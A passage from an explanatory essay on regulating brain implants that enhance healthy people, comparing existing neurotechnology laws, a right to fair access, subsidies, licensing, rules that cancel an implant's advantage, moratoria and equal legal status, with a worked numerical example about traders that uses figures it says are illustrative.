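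### What the laws leave out

The table shows what each instrument covers. "Power" means power that enhanced people might hold over the unenhanced.

| Instrument | Privacy | Safety | Coercion | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Yes | In general terms | In general terms | No | No |
| UNESCO's Recommendation, not binding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly for health | Partly, through equal opportunity |
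| Neural data laws in five US states | Yes | No | Only through consent | No | No |
| Vermont's act, no penalties | Yes | No | Yes | Nondiscrimination only | No |
| California's law on surveillance at work | Yes | No | Monitoring only | No | No |
| MIND Act, not passed | Study | Study | Study, then limits on federal agencies | Study of inequality | No |
| US device law | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Partly | Partly | Manipulation | No | No |
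| EU medical-device rules | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| China's research guidelines | Yes | Yes | Consent to research | In general terms | No |

Enhanced people have to obey the same laws as everyone else, which makes the last column less alarming than it looks. Someone who commits fraud with an implant is as guilty as someone who commits it by telephone, and an enhanced officer must still follow the laws of war.

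But some of the dangers would arise without anybody breaking these laws. None of the instruments in the table would clearly stop a company from reserving its best AI for people who wore its implant, although competition law might. None requires a minister with an implant to disclose it, or to say who can update its software. And none would help a person who lost their home by signing a contract that only enhanced people could understand.

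### A right to fair access

Yuste and a group of scientists, engineers and ethicists known as the Morningside Group published a set of proposals in *Nature* in 2017. They worried that augmentation would create new kinds of discrimination, and wanted national and international guidelines to limit which devices people could use and in what settings. They thought outright bans might drive the technology underground. By 2021, Yuste and his colleagues were campaigning for five neurorights, including fair access to mental augmentation. The others concerned identity, free will, mental privacy and bias in algorithms.

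There is good reason to want such a right, because an implant that improved thinking would, unlike most purchases, directly make the buyer better at earning money. Rich people could buy ability, use it to get richer, and buy more. Schooling already works this way to some extent, and most countries respond by making it free.

It is hard to decide what the right would entitle anyone to. If it only barred sellers from turning away customers because of race or religion, it would be cheap to provide but wouldn't help people who couldn't afford the device. If it required the state to supply implants, equipping 270 million American adults at Neuralink's assumed price of $50,000 would cost $13.5 trillion, nearly twice what the federal government spends in a year. Supplying only the 20% who told Pew they wanted one would still cost $2.7 trillion, not counting upgrades.

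Other scholars doubt the need for neurorights. The legal philosopher Christoph Bublitz argued in 2022 that existing human rights, such as freedom of thought and privacy, already cover most of what the campaigners want, and that carelessly inventing new rights could devalue the old ones. The Emotiv case supports him, since the court ordered remedies that were available without the amendment. A new right can still be useful if it makes officials pay attention to something they were ignoring. But it seems better to write detailed rules under the old rights than to announce a new right and leave the details for later, as Vermont did.

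The objection that neurorights duplicate existing rights is weakest against the right to fair access. International law recognises a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, and UNESCO's Recommendation refers to it, but nobody has established that it entitles a healthy person to an implant. Fair access is therefore the most original item on Yuste's list, and also the one legislators have shown the least interest in enacting. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno left it out of their earlier, much-cited list of four neurorights, published in 2017.

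### Subsidies and Buchanan's institute

A government could pay for implants without recognising a right to them. It might start with people whose work helps others, such as medical researchers, and stop if the results were disappointing. As a large buyer, it could also insist on conditions that individual customers can't negotiate, such as guaranteed repairs and decoders that work with any company's AI. Those conditions would be valuable even if the subsidy was small.

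The main objection to subsidies is that they might pay for a race like Anna and Ben's. Public money is well spent only on enhancements that do more than raise a person's rank. Governments may hesitate to fund even those, because few people in the British survey wanted the state or insurers to pay.

Allen Buchanan, with the lawyer Tony Cole and the political scientist Robert Keohane, proposed an international body to deal with useful inventions that spread too slowly. Their Global Institute for Justice in Innovation would offer prizes and grants for making inventions cheap and widely available, and longer patents for companies that cooperated. As a last resort, it could authorise other manufacturers to copy a product, with compensation for the patent holder.

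Compulsory licensing would work well for a pill, because a factory that is allowed to copy a drug can usually make it, and patients can take it at home. Permission to copy Neuralink's implant would be much less useful without the surgical robot, the decoder software, the recordings that trained it and enough surgeons. The threat of compulsory licences might also discourage investors, although they would still be compensated. The institute could help more if someone developed an interface that didn't require surgery. It would first have to decide which inventions deserved to spread. Its founders meant it for innovations that help people escape disadvantage, so an implant that helped traders beat other traders wouldn't be a strong candidate.

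### Licences and limits on use

Governments could require a licence for enhancement, as they already do for dangerous activities such as flying planes. The ethicist Veljko Dubljević has proposed such a system for stimulant drugs, under which healthy users would take a course on the effects, pass a test and carry extra insurance. This would ensure that buyers understood the risks to themselves, but it would do less to protect other people, because someone planning a crime could also pass the test.

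A licence for an implant is also useful only if it can be revoked. A driver who loses a licence can still travel by other means, but revoking a licence for a memory implant might mean switching off part of how someone thinks, which is closer to a medical intervention than a fine. Employers could use a public register of enhanced people to discriminate, and attackers could use it to choose targets. It would make more sense to require licences only for particular activities, such as flying armed drones.

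Sports and games go further and ban some advantages completely. Chess players may not consult a computer during a tournament, presumably even through an implant. The American stock exchange IEX uses a subtler method, delaying incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second so that traders with the fastest connections can't exploit everyone else's slightly outdated prices. The delay works against any source of speed, including ones that don't exist yet.

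Rules like this are also better than a ban on implants because a ban would exclude disabled people who need an implant to work, such as T15, while a rule that targets only the advantage would not. For example, an army could require at least twenty seconds between an officer receiving information about a target and approving a strike. An officer who approved by thought would then gain nothing over one who clicked, and both would have to take time to look at the information.

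Better judgement is harder to neutralise, because making a trader wait does not remove it. But a government could at least control who influences the devices of people in public office. It could require officials to declare their implants, have independent engineers check every software update, and disconnect from outside AI during important votes. Applying these rules only to implants would arguably be unfair, because a minister who follows a chatbot's advice on a laptop may be just as easily influenced. The disclosure rules could cover both implants and chatbots.

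### A moratorium or a treaty

Governments could also agree to stop enhancement, at least temporarily. The Morningside Group wanted strict regulation of military neurotechnology and said that any moratorium should be global and led by a UN commission. A pause would give researchers time to study how patients fare over decades, and it could prevent countries from racing to enhance their soldiers.

A moratorium on selling implants to healthy people would do unusually little harm now, because nobody sells them. Companies have promised investors such products but don't yet have millions of customers who would object to losing them. Once people had organised their careers around a device, a ban would hurt them much more and might be cruel.

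Enforcing a treaty would be difficult. Inspectors could not tell whether a device was for restoration or enhancement by visiting a factory or an operating theatre. They would have to examine software and medical records, which armies would be reluctant to show them. People could also go abroad for surgery, as Phil Kennedy did. A treaty might still considerably reduce the number of enhanced people, even if it missed some, since an enhanced army would need thousands of operations and long-term support. But a country that wanted faster weapons could build autonomous weapons without breaking the treaty.

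### Guaranteeing equal legal status

Regardless of who gets access, countries could declare that enhancement never changes a person's legal status. An enhanced citizen would still have one vote, and an unenhanced citizen could still sign contracts and serve on juries. This would cost almost nothing and would not require settling the moral status of post-persons. Judges already apply the same murder law whatever the victim's intelligence, without needing a theory of personhood.

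Equal legal rights would not be enough for unenhanced people who couldn't understand the contracts they signed. Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others", and countries must give them the support they need to use it. Many countries still appoint guardians who decide for them. A similar rule for unenhanced people would require governments to keep courts and contracts usable for them, perhaps by paying for an independent AI that explained contracts on an ordinary screen.

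The objection to this approach is that laws depend on who holds power. If enhanced people controlled the courts and the army, they could repeal or ignore the guarantee. The guarantee would be most useful before then, while unenhanced voters were still a majority and could defend it.

### A device that sells to 10,000 people a year

Suppose a company sells an implant that makes people better traders, and they lose the advantage when they use the same AI on a laptop instead. The company sells 10,000 implants a year at $50,000 each in a profession of 200,000 people, and one operation in a hundred does serious, lasting harm. All of these figures except the price are invented.

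After five years, a quarter of the traders have the implant. If a share *s* have it, the chance that only one of two traders picked at random has it is 2*s*(1 − *s*). The table compares open sale with two levels of subsidy and with a rule that cancels the implant's advantage, as IEX's delay cancels the advantage of speed.

| Policy over five years | Traders with implants | Unequal pairs | Seriously harmed |
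|---|---|---|---|
| Open sale, 10,000 a year | 50,000 | 37.5% | 500 |
| Partial subsidy, 20,000 a year | 100,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Free implants for all, 40,000 a year | 200,000 | 0% | 2,000 |
| A rule that cancels the advantage | Very few | Close to 0% | Very few |

The partial subsidy harms twice as many people as open sale and makes unequal contests more common. Each trader without an implant is also worse off, facing an enhanced rival half the time instead of a quarter. Access must be nearly universal to close the gap, and some people will always refuse. If a fifth of the traders refused free implants, 32% of pairs would still be unequal, and the refusers would face an enhanced rival 80% of the time.

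Free implants for everyone would cost $10 billion and harm 1,500 more people than open sale. If one trader's profit is mostly another's loss, nearly all of that harm would bring no overall benefit. The traders would also depend on one company, which might be able to tell what the whole market was about to do, and a faulty update could affect all of them on the same morning. Requiring the implant to work with several suppliers' software would reduce these risks, but just as many people would need surgery. For trading, a rule that cancels the advantage would be much better where one is possible. If the advantage comes from better judgement and no rule can cancel it, a tax on the extra profits would at least compensate the people who lost out.

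The answer would be different if the implant made people better at finding new medicines. The 2,000 injuries would still be terrible, but patients all over the world might benefit, and a government could reasonably pay for volunteers to have the implant. The government still wouldn't need to give everybody one, because patients without implants would benefit from the new drugs too.

Now suppose that armies buy the 10,000 implants a year for their officers, who become better at command. The state pays, so price keeps nobody out. The officers need protection from being ordered to have surgery or denied promotion for refusing, and independent engineers should control the software so that neither the supplier nor a ruler can use it to control the officers. A minimum time for reviewing each strike would protect civilians, though a country might accept it only if its rivals did too. Wider access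 would do almost nothing for those civilians, because having the same implant would make them no safer from a general who wanted to stay in power.
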